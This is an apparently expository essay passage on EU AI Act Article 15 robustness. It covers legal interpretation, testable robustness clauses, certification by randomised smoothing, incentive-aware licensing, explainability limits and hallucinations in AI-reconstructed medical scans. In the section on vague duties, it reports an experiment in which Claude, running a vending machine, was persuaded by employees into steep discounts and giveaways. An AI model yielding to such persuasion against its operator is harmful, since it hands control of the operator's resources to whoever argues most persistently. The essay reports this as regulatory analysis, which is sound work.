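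The claim that Article 15 covers the systems in question is also too broad. Higham describes the high-risk category as "essentially any circumstance where decisions might substantially affect humans", but the actual category is narrower. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that a system is high-risk if it belongs to certain regulated products, usually as a safety component, or if its use falls within eight areas listed in Annex III of the Act, such as education and the administration of justice.

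Two of Higham's examples are mostly outside Article 15. The first is graffiti on a road sign that fools a driverless car. Article 15 does not apply directly to cars, because they come under Section B of the Act's Annex I, which lists products that have their own approval systems. The second is a slightly altered passport photo. Passport gates only confirm that people are who they claim to be, and Annex III excludes systems that do only that. Article 15 does cover a system that searches camera footage for a suspect's face, so Higham's third example, coloured spectacles that defeat face recognition, is relevant there. But spectacles make a large, visible change to part of an image, whereas most of the inevitability theorems concern small changes to the whole image.

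The survey also quotes amendments that the European Parliament adopted in June 2023 as if they were the Act now in force. This error matters little, because the quoted sentence differs from the final one only by the word "behaviour" and some grammar. More seriously, the quotation stops just before the sentence about "the relevant circumstances and the risks".

### Does "resilient" mean "never fooled"?

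A lawyer could defend the strict reading from the Act's wording. Paragraph 4 requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" against accidents, but paragraph 5 requires them to be "resilient" against attacks, without the qualifier. The argument would be that the legislators knew how to soften the duty and chose not to. The phrase about circumstances and risks describes the technical solutions, so on this reading a provider may choose which solutions to use but must still make the system resilient.

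The rest of paragraph 5 makes this hard to maintain. It lists measures to detect, respond to and resolve attacks, which a provider would need only if some attacks got through. Paragraph 1 also applies to the whole Article, and it requires an appropriate level of cybersecurity.

Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, also conclude that the Act doesn't expect full resistance to attack. They read Article 15 together with Article 8, under which authorities must take the state of the art into account when they judge compliance, and Article 9, which requires providers to reduce risks until the remaining, or residual, risk is acceptable. Article 82 supports their reading. It lets authorities demand corrective measures from the provider of a system that complies with the Act but is still dangerous, and hardly any such system could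 exist if compliance required a system to be perfect.

The strict reading would also turn Article 15 into a ban on neural networks in hiring, education, policing and several other areas. The legislators listed their bans in Article 5, and one stated aim of the Act is to promote the uptake of trustworthy AI, so they probably did not intend an article on technical quality to impose a much larger ban.

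No court has applied Article 15 to a product, but the EU's Court of Justice has ruled on very similar wording in the General Data Protection Regulation, which requires "a level of security appropriate to the risk". In 2019 hackers broke into Bulgaria's tax agency and published data on millions of people, some of whom sued. The court held in December 2023 that the break-in alone did not prove that the agency's security was inappropriate, but that the agency had to prove it was appropriate. If the court treats Article 15 the same way, one successful adversarial example won't prove a violation, but a provider who has never tested for them will struggle to prove that it complied.

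In July 2026 the legislators spelled out this approach for a different duty. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the AI Act, bans AI systems that make realistic intimate images of people without their consent. If the provider did not intend this use but users could foreseeably make such images with the system, the ban applies only if the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. According to recital 12, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such images or make them sufficiently unlikely. If users get around the safeguards, the recital requires the provider to take reasonable corrective measures. Article 15 has no such explanation, and a sentence or two of this kind would have answered Higham.

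### Where a theorem could still contradict the law

An inevitability theorem doesn't contradict the sentence "every system must be appropriately protected", because Article 15 doesn't set a level of protection that the theorem rules out.

This reverses part of the survey's warning about unquantified rules. A theorem can't contradict a rule without numbers. In the made-up example where accuracy and stability conflict, no classifier can beat 95% accuracy under attack, so no product could meet a standard that required 97%. A standard that required an "appropriate" combination of accuracy and robustness could be met at 95%. The survey's advice to acknowledge the theorems is therefore sound for the committees that set the numbers.

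Paragraph 4 uses the words "as resilient as possible". With Article 8 in mind, a court would almost certainly take "possible" to mean what competent engineers can do at the time. If it meant "mathematically possible", a company would break the law by failing to build the stable network that the 2021 theorem guarantees exists, and the one in the theorem's proof can be far too large to build.

Bastounis and colleagues' claim about illegality is partly right. Article 8 refers to what engineers can achieve and Article 9 to what risk is acceptable, so the best available system may still be too risky for its provider to sell legally. Whether the risk is acceptable depends on who might attack, what they stand to gain and what they can change. A person walking past a police camera can wear strange spectacles but can't add 1 to every colour value in the recording. Job applicants who upload a CV control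 every character of the file and have an obvious reason to manipulate the software that ranks it. The same weakness could therefore be acceptable in one product and unacceptable in another, and a theorem about classifiers in general can't show which.

### The cost of a vague duty

The word "appropriate" keeps Article 15 from being contradictory, but a provider who reads the Article still won't know what to build. Suppose a company finds that an attacker who changes each colour value by at most 2 can make its face-search system miss a suspect in 30% of attempts. Article 15 doesn't specify whether 30% is too high, whether 2 is the right limit, or whether the company should have tested attacks that use spectacles instead. Nolte and colleagues expect harmonised standards, Commission guidelines and the benchmarks of paragraph 2 to provide this detail, and wrote their analysis partly to help the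 people who draft them.

Until then, the duty still has some effect. The provider must keep technical documentation that demonstrates compliance, so it has to choose a level of robustness and defend the choice in writing. Under Article 13 it must also tell customers what level of robustness and cybersecurity it tested for, along with any known circumstances that could lower it. Instability is such a circumstance, so honest instructions for an image classifier would include a warning that small deliberate changes to an image can alter the answer. By including it, providers can acknowledge the inevitability results, which the legislators did not do.

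The wording also has to cover systems unlike image classifiers. Gardhouse and colleagues examine AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, and find that accuracy, consistency and robustness are poor measures of whether an agent does its job, though robustness comes closest. They describe an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude ran an office vending machine and employees talked it into steep discounts. An improved version did better at Anthropic, but at the *Wall Street Journal* it lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. A vending machine isn't a high-risk system, but the same kind of persuasion could work on an agent that handles job applications. The theorems about small perturbations don't help with persuasion, because there is no obvious norm for measuring how far an employee's request departs from an ordinary one. The word "appropriate" can be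 read to cover such cases, while a limit on pixel changes could not.

Some lawyers think the high-risk rules demand too much, for reasons that don't depend on any theorem. The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, complains of "overregulation and excessive demand on high-risk AI systems". She thinks the changes in the Digital Omnibus are more cosmetic than real and only give the EU more time.

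### The law in December 2026

Article 15 does not yet apply to any product. The general date for the high-risk rules was 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, which entered into force a few days earlier, postponed them. It did not change the wording of Article 15. The date Article 15 starts to apply and the checks before sale now depend on the type of system.

| Type of system | Article 15 applies from | Who checks before sale |
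|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses other than biometrics, such as hiring and education | 2 December 2027 | the provider itself |
| Biometric systems, such as face search | 2 December 2027 | the provider, if it has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's own specifications; otherwise an independent body |
| Products in Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices and lifts | 2 August 2028 | whoever checks the product under its own safety law |
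| Products in Section B of Annex I, such as cars, aircraft and machinery | not directly | the authorities for that sector, under rules that must reflect the Act |

For most Annex III uses, then, the company that chose the level of robustness also decides whether it was appropriate, unless an authority later disagrees. Some product laws also let manufacturers check their own products if they follow harmonised standards. The Omnibus allows this for products with high-risk AI only if standards or Commission specifications cover all of the Act's technical requirements, including Article 15. Only the quality-management standard had been published by late October 2026, so manufacturers could not yet check these products themselves under this rule.

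The Omnibus also created or clarified some exceptions to Article 15. If a company has lawfully sold one unit of a system before the rules start, it may keep selling the same design without meeting them. A face-search system that first goes on sale in November 2027 could stay on the market for years without meeting them. A significant change to the design ends this exception, so a provider that rebuilds an old system to make it more robust may also have to meet all the other high-risk duties. For products in Section A, the Commission can limit how Article 15 applies where the product's own safety law gives at least equal protection.

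A high-risk system can also satisfy the cybersecurity part of Article 15 by meeting the security requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act, a separate EU law on the security of digital products. That law requires products to reach the market "without known exploitable vulnerabilities". The requirement depends on a risk assessment, and a vulnerability is "exploitable" only if an attacker could use it under practical conditions. Mathematicians may find more to object to in this requirement, because researchers know how to fool almost any image classifier. However, a perturbation that works only for someone with the network's weights might not count as an exploitable vulnerability.

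National market surveillance authorities normally enforce the Act once a product is on sale. With some exceptions, the Commission's AI Office does so instead when the same company or group developed both the system and the general-purpose model it uses. For example, the AI Office would normally supervise a hiring tool that OpenAI built on its own model.

Under Article 99, a provider that breaches its duties for high-risk systems faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €60 million. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts, so a start-up with a turnover of €10 million could be fined up to €300,000. Authorities must consider the technical and organisational measures the company took, so the penalty again depends on effort as well as on the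 result.

Neither Article 15 nor its recitals mention a theorem about instability. The legislators came closest in recital 37 of the Omnibus, which lists "poor robustness or accuracy" and "vulnerabilities to attacks by third parties" among the risks "inherent to AI systems". Higham might also call these risks inherent, but the recital cites no mathematics and draws no conclusion about what providers can achieve. Mathematics did not cause the postponement either. The reasons listed in recital 40 are late standards, late guidance, national authorities that did not exist yet, and the extra cost of complying without them.

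## Writing a robustness requirement that can be tested

The AI Act largely leaves standards committees to decide what level of robustness is "appropriate". Suppose a committee has to turn the sentence "The system shall be robust to small changes in its input" into a requirement that a laboratory can test. The provider can interpret anything the committee leaves open to suit itself. As a made-up example, take a gas company whose contractors photograph every pipe weld they make. A neural network labels each photograph "sound" or "cracked", and the company pays only for sound welds. Each photograph has 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 values in total.

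### Which changes, and how large?

Random changes to the input are the easiest for a system to withstand. The non-binding robustness guide from AESIA (2025), the Spanish agency that supervises AI, includes an example of a test that uses them. To test a system that detects false complaints, the tester takes equal numbers of true and false complaints, replaces 5% of the words in each with random words from a general Spanish list, and checks how much the system's answers vary.

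Suppose the system labels a false complaint "true" when one particular word is swapped for another, and the list has 10,000 words. Each altered copy then has a 1 in 200,000 chance of containing that swap. A tester who makes 1,000 copies has a 0.5% chance of finding it, but someone who wants to deceive the system can search for it deliberately. The provider would pass the test without cheating, and the system would be no safer against fraud.

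For the welds, the committee therefore has to cover deliberate changes and needs a norm to measure them. If it chooses the Euclidean norm with a limit of 1.16, it also has to fix the scale. On a scale from 0 to 1, an attacker can change one colour value from its minimum to its maximum within this limit. On a scale from 0 to 255, the attacker can move one colour value by only a single step, so a provider that picks this scale without saying so promises almost no robustness.

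A norm also fails to cover many ordinary accidents. If a contractor tilts the camera slightly, many colour values change by a lot, although the weld looks the same. Part 2 of the series *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, uses rotation by up to 5 degrees as an example. The committee would have to list such changes separately, each with its own limit.

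### Which photographs, and what share of them?

If 2% of welds are cracked, a system that labels every photograph "sound" is right 98% of the time. Changing a photograph never changes its label, so the system would meet a requirement of 98% accuracy under small changes. If the committee measures accuracy only on cracked welds, a system that labels everything "cracked" would pass. So the rule needs separate accuracy thresholds for cracked and sound welds.

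Who picks the photographs also matters. A provider would choose sharp, well-lit ones because those are what it has, perhaps without any bad intent. Even a fair sample can contain a misleading clue, like the blue line on the fire trucks in Thesing and colleagues' example. If inspectors had circled every cracked weld in chalk before the contractors took the photographs, a network could pass the test by detecting the chalk rather than the cracks.

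### Which attacker?

A contractor with a cracked weld has a reason to cheat and controls the photograph until it reaches the company. The rule has to state whether the tester may use the network's weights, how many attempts the tester gets, and which attack to run. If the rule does not name the attack, a provider will be tempted to report the result of one that its network resists. The Fast Gradient Sign Method changes every colour value once, in the direction that increases the network's error. Projected Gradient Descent takes many smaller steps and recalculates the direction after each one. Some networks resist the first attack but fail against the second.

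The company could also make the attack harder without changing the network. A camera that digitally signs its files would reveal any later editing. But the contractor could still photograph somebody else's sound weld, which is probably the easiest attack, and no rule about small changes would stop it.

### What three million clean tests prove

Suppose the committee wants the system to fail on at most one photograph in a million in ordinary use. If the true failure rate is $f$, the probability of getting through $n$ independent trials without a failure is

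$$(1-f)^n \approx e^{-nf}.$$

If a system fails at rate $f$, the probability that it gets through $n$ independent trials without a failure is about $e^{-nf}$, which drops to 5% when $nf$ is about 3. After $n$ trials without a failure, the tester can therefore state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below $3/n$. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure. If a single failure occurs, the bound rises to about $4.7/n$, and the tester needs about 4.7 million trials in total.

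A video camera that records 30 frames a second produces three million photographs in 28 hours, so a provider could film a few hundred welds and present the frames as three million trials. The frames aren't independent, because a network that reads one correctly will usually read the next one correctly too, so the evidence is worth closer to a few hundred trials. A provider can also take the test repeatedly with different versions of a system. A system that fails exactly once in a million has a 5% chance of passing, so if the provider submits 20 versions that are all this bad, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes.

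The bound holds only while the photographs come from the same source as the test photographs. It stops applying if the company buys new cameras, and it doesn't cover attackers, who don't pick photographs at random. The network that Gilmer and colleagues trained on two spheres made no errors in 20 million random trials, which puts its failure rate below about one in 7 million, but nearly every point still had an error close by.

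*Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) goes further and argues that it is impossible to know whether a benchmark of any size indicates how a deep-learning model will behave in future. It contrasts AI rules with crash tests. A car that withstands a crash at 50 km/h will withstand one at 30, because physics links speed to force, but the paper argues that nothing comparable links a network's answers on different inputs. This claim seems too strong, because the $3/n$ bound requires only independent draws from the same source and no theory of how the network works. The claim is right about inputs from a different source, and for those the committee needs a guarantee that extends beyond the tested photographs.

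### Certificates from random noise

A certificate proves that a photograph's label survives every change up to length $R$. It therefore also covers every smaller change, which is, on a small scale, what makes crash tests work. Exact verification can provide certificates for small networks, such as those for aircraft collision avoidance, but it becomes very slow for large ones. Randomised smoothing needs less computation, and Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved its standard theorem in 2019. An earlier version relied on differential privacy, a numerical rule for protecting people in published statistics.

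The method changes how the system answers. It makes many copies of the photograph and adds random noise to every colour value, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The network labels each noisy copy, and the system's answer is the most common label. If a share $p$ of all possible noisy copies gets that label, and $p$ is more than a half, no change shorter than

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

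can alter the answer, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is again the inverse of the normal distribution function.

Suppose a network labels 99% of the noisy copies "cracked". The proof finds the easiest network to fool among all those that do this. That network divides the space of photographs with a flat boundary, with 99% of the noisy copies on the "cracked" side. Only 1% of a normal distribution lies more than 2.33 standard deviations above its centre, so the boundary is $2.33\sigma$ away from the photograph. If an attacker moves the photograph by less than that, more than half of the noisy copies are still on the "cracked" side, so the majority label stays the same.

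With $\sigma$ = 0.5, $p$ = 0.99 and colour values between 0 and 1, $R$ is about 1.16. Spread evenly over 150,528 values, this is 0.76 of a grey level (a step of 1/255) per value. If an attacker shifts every value by one full grey level, which nobody would see, the change has length 1.52 and falls outside the guarantee.

A much larger $R$ is hard to get. The provider can only estimate $p$. If 100,000 noisy copies all get the same label, it can state with 99.9% confidence that $p$ is at least 0.99993, which gives $R = 3.8\sigma$. Ten million copies would raise this only to $4.8\sigma$. More noise would also increase $R$, but $\sigma = 0.5$ already means a typical shift of 127 grey levels, and the network has to detect a hairline crack through that noise. Changes of up to 8 grey levels per value can have a length of up to 12.2. To cover them all, the provider would need noise with a standard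 deviation of about 3.2, over three times the distance from black to white.

Other kinds of noise don't solve this. Blum, Dick, Manoj and Zhang proved in 2020 that noise that can certify a given change to every value, for any network, must have a standard deviation that grows in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$ for nearly all of the $n$ values. Kumar, Levine, Goldstein and Feizi proved the same year that, at a fixed noise level, the certified change per value shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{n}$ for a wide class of noise that is independent from value to value. Both theorems are about certificates that treat the network as a black box, so they may not apply to a method that uses the weights. The growth in $n$ is also less serious for photographs than it looks, because neighbouring pixels repeat much of the same information, so a larger picture of the same weld can tolerate more noise.

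On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs with 1,000 labels, Cohen and colleagues certified the correct label for 49% of test images against changes of length 0.5. By 2022 Carlini and colleagues had reached 71%, using an image generator to remove the noise before classification. They certified 54% against changes of length 1. These numbers rose so quickly that a committee should look up the current record before setting a threshold.

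A provider could also comply with a certificate requirement only on paper. A system that calls every weld "sound" would get a perfect certificate for every photograph. Certificates also cover only the smoothed system, so a provider could certify that system in the laboratory and then ship the plain network, which answers thousands of times faster but has no guarantee.

### A draft clause

With these gaps closed, the committee's sentence might become:

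> The testing body draws 1,000 photographs of cracked welds and 1,000 of sound welds at random from the past year's work. The provider does not see them in advance. For at least 900 photographs of each kind, the system as shipped must give the correct label, with a certificate at 99.9% confidence that no change to the photograph of Euclidean length 1.16 or less would alter that label. Colour values are scaled from 0 to 1 for this measurement. The testing body then attacks the same photographs using Projected Gradient Descent with full access to the system, changing each colour value by at most 4 of 255 steps. No more than 100 photographs of each kind may end up with a wrong label. The provider repeats the test after every change to the network or the cameras.

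The clause still needs details, such as the number of attack steps and a separate test for tilted cameras. The sample size is reasonable because, if exactly 900 cracked welds pass, the testing body can be 95% confident that the true pass rate is at least 88%.

The clause has two limits on pixel changes because a contractor could make larger changes unnoticed than a provider can certify against. A shift of 4 steps in every value has a length of 6.1, about five times what the certificate covers. For the larger changes, the committee has to rely on an attack, which can prove only that the system is weak.

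### What the standards specify

The published standards look more like instructions for writing such a clause than the clause itself. Part 2 of the ISO/IEC series covers formal methods, which can prove that a network is robust, find a counterexample, or end without a result. Under the ISO/IEC definition, a stability criterion must contain the set of inputs, the set of outputs and the expected property, but the developer supplies the numbers. Part 2 also warns that a guarantee for one test image doesn't extend to other images.

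Part 3 of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025) covers statistical methods and was still a draft in December 2025. It describes robustness as the ability to maintain performance "under any circumstances", which no system could do. The detailed provisions are less demanding. The developer must specify the perturbations, set a failure-rate threshold before the assessment, and justify the threshold in writing. The system counts as robust if its failure rate is below that threshold. The draft gives no thresholds.

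A weld company's provider could take advantage of this in several ways. If it sets no threshold at the start of the project, the draft lets it choose one during development based on a "baseline performance evaluation", so it can measure performance first and set the threshold just below the result. The draft also lets it measure robustness as the drop in performance between normal and difficult conditions. A system that is right 55% of the time on good photographs and 54% on bad ones would do very well on that measure. For adversarial robustness, the draft lists both the one-step and the many-step attack as suitable, and doesn't require the many-step attack, which is stronger. However, the provider must justify each choice in writing, which gives an inspector something to challenge.

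These international standards aren't harmonised standards, so following them gives no presumption of compliance with the AI Act. A joint CEN and CENELEC committee, JTC 21, is writing the European standards. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted an "exceptional and temporary measure" to speed up the delayed work. AESIA's guide, revised that December, still put accuracy and robustness in one planned standard, prEN 18229-2. But according to the *AI trustworthiness framework* entry from DIN, the German standards body, robustness became a separate Part 5 on 4 August 2026. DIN lists accuracy as Part 4, begun the same day. The abstract on StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* page shows that Part 2 now covers transparency.

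DIN lists no draft of Part 5 yet, so European providers have no harmonised text or numerical threshold for robustness to work from. Accuracy and robustness conflict for some data, so separate documents could set thresholds for them that no system can meet together, unless the same people check the documents against each other. DIN assigns both parts to the same European working group, which should help.

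The standard on attacks is further along. CEN and CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the draft prEN 18282, supports the cybersecurity paragraph of Article 15 and went out for comment in May 2026. It groups its measures against adversarial attacks under the Act's five verbs, from "prevent" to "control". It also has clauses on adversarial testing, on what the tester should assume the attacker knows, and on acceptance criteria. The last is less than a page long, which leaves little room for thresholds that suit every kind of system.

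### Which rules can a regulator enforce?

A numerical requirement must also account for companies' incentives. Suppose a test costs €100,000, a licence is worth €10 million, and a bad system passes 5% of the time. A provider with a bad system then has a financial reason to apply, because a 5% chance of the licence is worth €500,000, more than the fee. The regulator can remove this incentive by keeping the chance that a bad system passes below the fee divided by the value of the licence, here 1%. For the one-in-a-million requirement, that means 4.6 million clean trials instead of three million.

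Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) formalise this reasoning in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*. In their model, a provider pays a fee to enter the market and chooses from a menu of licences. Each licence sets the maximum price the provider may charge, depending on how its system performs on test evidence. The ideal menu makes entry unprofitable for every provider that breaks the rule and profitable, on average, for every provider that complies. They prove that such a menu exists if and only if the set of non-compliant systems is closed and convex. Convexity here means that randomly choosing between two non-compliant systems for each input always produces another non-compliant system.

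The draft clause fails this condition, even without its certificates. Suppose system A mislabels 20% of cracked welds and no sound ones, while system B mislabels 20% of sound welds and no cracked ones. Each breaks one of the 10% limits. A provider could still pass by tossing a coin for each photograph to decide which system answers. It would then mislabel 10% of each kind without having improved either system. Singh and colleagues point out that checklists of separate requirements tend to have this problem.

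They suggest two remedies, neither of them attractive for gas pipes. The regulator can ban every system whose results a mixture of bad systems could match. This would also exclude a single system that mislabels 6% of each kind, because a mixture of two systems that each mislabel 12% of a different kind would produce the same results. Or the regulator can replace the checklist with a weighted average, which would let a provider make up for missed cracks by doing well on sound welds.

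The theorem is less of an obstacle than this suggests, because it assumes that a licence's value depends on a single draw of evidence. Take a rule that an electronic coin must land heads more than 40% and less than 60% of the time. Mixing a 30% coin with a 70% coin gives a fair one, so the theorem rules out an ideal menu. But suppose the licence pays only if two independent tosses differ. They differ 48% of the time for a coin at either limit, more often for coins between the limits, and less often for coins outside them. If the payment is the fee divided by 0.48, entry is profitable exactly for the coins that comply. A similar method with more draws works for checklists like the one for welds, though the reward for some compliant providers would be tiny. Since laboratories nearly always test many inputs, a committee shouldn't give up a checklist because of this theorem.

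The model's other assumptions also limit its reach. Providers must know how good their systems are and care only about expected profit, and the regulator must see only outputs. Under the AI Act, authorities can demand documentation and, under certain conditions, source code. Nobody sells licences that cap a provider's prices. The model is still useful as a warning about gaming, and the licences separated a good network from a bad one in an experiment. Singh and colleagues trained two networks to tell land birds from water birds, using photographs in which 95% of the water birds appeared in front of water. The ordinary network relied on the background and never earned back its entry fee of 15. The other was trained to do well on every combination of bird and background, and its licence grew to the cap of 250.

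### Can a regulator demand an explanation?

Some laws also require AI systems to be explainable. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) argues that some of these requirements are unenforceable. Rao treats an explanation as a simpler function that imitates the system, and measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that computes the function. If the explanation's program is clearly shorter than the system's, the two must disagree on at least one input, because otherwise the shorter program would also compute the system. Rao uses this to derive a "regulatory impossibility" theorem, which states that no framework can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand, and negligible error.

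The step about a single disagreement is sound but doesn't support much. If an explanation of a yes-or-no loan system is wrong about one applicant in a trillion, its worst-case error is 100%, but its average error is too small for anyone to notice. For systems that return a score, Rao's proof depends on the smallest possible error becoming large as systems get more complex, which doesn't follow. If a long, complicated program scrambles the last decimal place of a credit score, the score is very complex, but a short formula can still explain everything about it that matters.

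Some functions resist explanation even on average. Rao proves that when a function gives random yes-or-no answers, any program up to about 18% as long as its full table of answers gets at least a quarter of the inputs wrong. The theorem as printed also covers programs almost as long as the table, but the proof doesn't extend that far. A useful AI system isn't random, though, because it has learned regularities. Rao also shows that explanations can be much simpler if they only have to hold near one input, or if the data vary in few independent ways.

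Kolmogorov complexity is also a doubtful measure of how hard something is to understand, since a good random-number generator can be short but baffling, while a telephone directory is long but easy to follow. Nobody can compute it in general, so a regulator couldn't use it to check whether a demand is feasible.

Rao suggests that Article 13 of the AI Act may contain such a contradiction, because it requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret their output, while the Act also requires accuracy. But Article 13 doesn't require a short program that imitates the whole system. A weld inspector who sees which part of the photograph led to the label "cracked" can interpret the output and check it against the pipe. The theorem would matter if a law required a complete explanation that was simple enough for a person to follow and correct for every input. Rao advises legislators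 to state what kind of explanation they will accept, which inputs it must cover, and how much error they will tolerate. For the weld system, that could mean requiring it to mark the suspected crack and counting how often an inspector finds one there.

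## Medical scans: a stability theorem meets device approval

In many newer medical scanners, a neural network helps to produce the image. Such a network can remove a tumour from the image or add one, and mathematicians have proved theorems about when this must happen. A radiologist who doubts the image can't look inside the patient to check it, unlike an inspector who can check a network's label by looking at the weld. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell the software.

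### Filling in what the scanner did not measure

An MRI scanner doesn't photograph the body. Each measurement is a weighted sum of all the pixel values in the final image, and it records how strongly the image contains a wave pattern of a certain width and direction. Software then has to reconstruct the image from these sums. In symbols,

$$y = Ax + e,$$

where $x$ is the image, $A$ contains the weights, $e$ is noise and $y$ is the list of measurements.

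An image of 320 by 320 pixels has 102,400 unknown values, so a simple scanner needs 102,400 measurements to determine it. The patient has to lie still throughout, so hospitals would like to take fewer. At 8-fold acceleration the scanner takes only 12,800, and infinitely many images fit them equally well. A similar problem arises in CT when the scanner takes X-rays from only a few angles.

Suppose an image has two pixels and the scanner measures only their sum, 10. The pixels could be 5 and 5, or 9 and 1. A classical method chooses between such images using a rule that people wrote. Sparse regularisation, for example, looks for an image that fits the measurements and consists of only a few basic patterns. A neural network learns from past scans which images are typical. If the two pixels were nearly always equal in those scans, the network will return 5 and 5, even for the rare patient whose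 pixels are 9 and 1.

### Two patients with nearly the same measurements

Let $x$ be a healthy patient's image and $x'$ the same image with a tumour. Suppose a reconstruction method $\Psi$ recovers both, each with an error of at most $\epsilon$. Colbrook, Antun and Hansen, in *The difficulty of computing stable and accurate neural networks* (2022), show that the two outputs must then be far apart:

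$$\|\Psi(Ax)-\Psi(Ax')\| \ge \|x-x'\| - 2\epsilon.$$

If the tumour has Euclidean norm 10 and $\epsilon$ is 1, the outputs differ by at least 8. If the two sets of measurements differ by 0.1, the method magnifies that difference by a factor of at least 80. Noise of size 0.1 can then make the tumour appear or disappear.

A more stable method will instead copy the tumour into the healthy patient's image, as Gottschling, Antun and colleagues proved in *The troublesome kernel* (2020). The kernel is the set of image changes that leave every measurement unchanged. Suppose a detail changes the measurements by at most $\delta$, the method never magnifies a change in its input by more than a factor $L$, and it recovers the image with the detail to within $\delta$. If the method is then given the measurements of the image without the detail, plus noise of size up to $\delta$, its input differs from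 the measurements of the image with the detail by at most $2\delta$. The output therefore moves by at most $2L\delta$ and stays within $(1+2L)\delta$ of the image with the detail. For $\delta = 0.1$ and $L = 5$ this bound is 1.1, so the healthy patient's image would show most of a tumour of size 10 on the same scale.

Researchers call a realistic but false feature like this a hallucination. Gottschling and colleagues produced one by training a network to recover a brain image into which they had drawn a thumb and a Mickey Mouse. They simulated 5-fold acceleration and designed the Mickey Mouse, but not the thumb, to be invisible in the measurements. When they gave the network the measurements of the plain brain, its reconstruction contained the Mickey Mouse but not the thumb.

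If the measurements of the two patients are identical, no method can reconstruct both images correctly. It can show the tumour in both images, in neither, or at half strength in both. Colbrook and colleagues show that a simple form of adversarial training produces the half-strength result. This limit also applies to classical methods, because the missing information was never measured.

### Six networks under test

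These theorems don't show how often real networks fail. In *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction* (2020), Antun, Renna and colleagues tested six networks in three ways. First, they searched for tiny changes to the image or measurements that altered the reconstruction as much as possible. Then they added small but visible details, such as card symbols and the words "CAN U SEE IT", and checked whether these survived. Finally, they gave the networks more or fewer measurements than in training. Dashes in the table mark combinations for which the main paper describes no result.

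| Network | Scan and share of measurements taken | Tiny change | Added details | More measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUTOMAP | brain MRI, 60% | severe errors | preserved | not possible |
| DAGAN | brain MRI, 20% | – | blurred | worse image |
| Deep MRI | heart MRI, 33% | severe errors | preserved | better image |
| MRI-VN | knee MRI, 15% | severe errors | partly lost | no improvement |
| Med 50 | CT, 50 lines | moderate instability | – | worse image |
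| Ell 50 | CT, 50 lines, trained only on ellipses | – | lost | worse image |

The last column matters in a hospital because some scanners let the operator choose the acceleration for each scan. An operator who takes extra measurements to get a better look at something suspicious could get a worse image. Antun and colleagues conclude that a manufacturer might need hundreds of separately trained networks to cover all the settings, and would have to test each one.

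People rarely tamper with medical scans, so the harmful changes that researchers find by searching matter mainly if similar changes occur by accident. Antun and colleagues took a change that made Deep MRI produce a false feature and added random noise a quarter of the change's size. The false feature remained, so the harmful changes fill a region around the one they found. Accidental noise therefore has a nonzero chance of causing the error, but that chance could be negligible, for the same reason that random noise rarely fools a linear classifier.

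A direct test with random noise is more worrying. In the first version of their paper, Gottschling and colleagues drew 100 random noise patterns for the same network and picked the one that did the most visible damage. They repeated this with 20 new patterns and then with just one. The reconstruction contained a false dark area each time. The test covered only one network and one image, so it doesn't provide an error rate for hospitals.

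### Hallucinations without an attack

In 2020 Facebook's AI laboratory and New York University ran the second fastMRI challenge, a public competition to reconstruct accelerated MRI scans. Six radiologists judged how well the leading entries showed disease. *Deep Learning for Accelerated and Robust MRI Reconstruction* (2024), a review of the field, says the organisers found that many of the top models hallucinated and that some hallucinations made abnormal structures look normal. The structural similarity index, a standard measure of how alike two images are, did not detect them. *Results of the 2020 fastMRI Challenge for Machine Learning MR Image Reconstruction* (Muckley, Riemenschneider and colleagues, 2020) reports that the radiologists had mixed opinions of the images at 8-fold acceleration and of those in a track that tested how well the models generalise.

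A commercial product has shown similar problems. *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues, 2026) quotes a clinical study that tested Deep Resolve Boost, Siemens's reconstruction software, on accelerated brain scans. Image quality was as good as or better than in the standard scans for 95.7% of the sequences (a sequence is one series of images taken with the same settings). Yet 84.8% of the accelerated sequences contained new artefacts, which are features that don't correspond to anything in the body. In two patients, artefacts in the temporal lobes could have been mistaken for disease, but doctors ruled it out using other images from the same examination. The study changed both the scanning speed and the software, so the software may not have caused all the artefacts.

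### A good network that no algorithm can find

Could better training solve the problem? Colbrook and colleagues proved that for some reconstruction problems it can't, even though a good network exists. They consider networks that have to solve the optimisation problems of sparse regularisation, and count a network as correct to $K$ digits if its error is at most $10^{-K}$. For any whole number $K$ above 2 and any number $L$ of training examples, there is a class of such problems with these properties:

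1. For every problem in the class, some network gives exact solutions.
2. No algorithm, even a randomised one, can compute a network correct to $K$ digits with probability greater than one half.
3. An algorithm can compute a network correct to $K-1$ digits, but no fixed number of training examples is always enough.
4. An algorithm can compute a network correct to $K-2$ digits from $L$ examples.

The problems are well-conditioned, so the usual numerical warning signs are absent. The difficulty arises because a computer can read only finitely many digits of each number. In a simplified example with two unknown pixels and one measurement, $a_1x_1 + a_2x_2 = 1$, the goal is to find the solution with the smallest $|x_1|+|x_2|$. When $a_1$ and $a_2$ are both close to 1, the solution is close to (1, 0) if $a_1$ is slightly larger and close to (0, 1) if $a_2$ is slightly larger.

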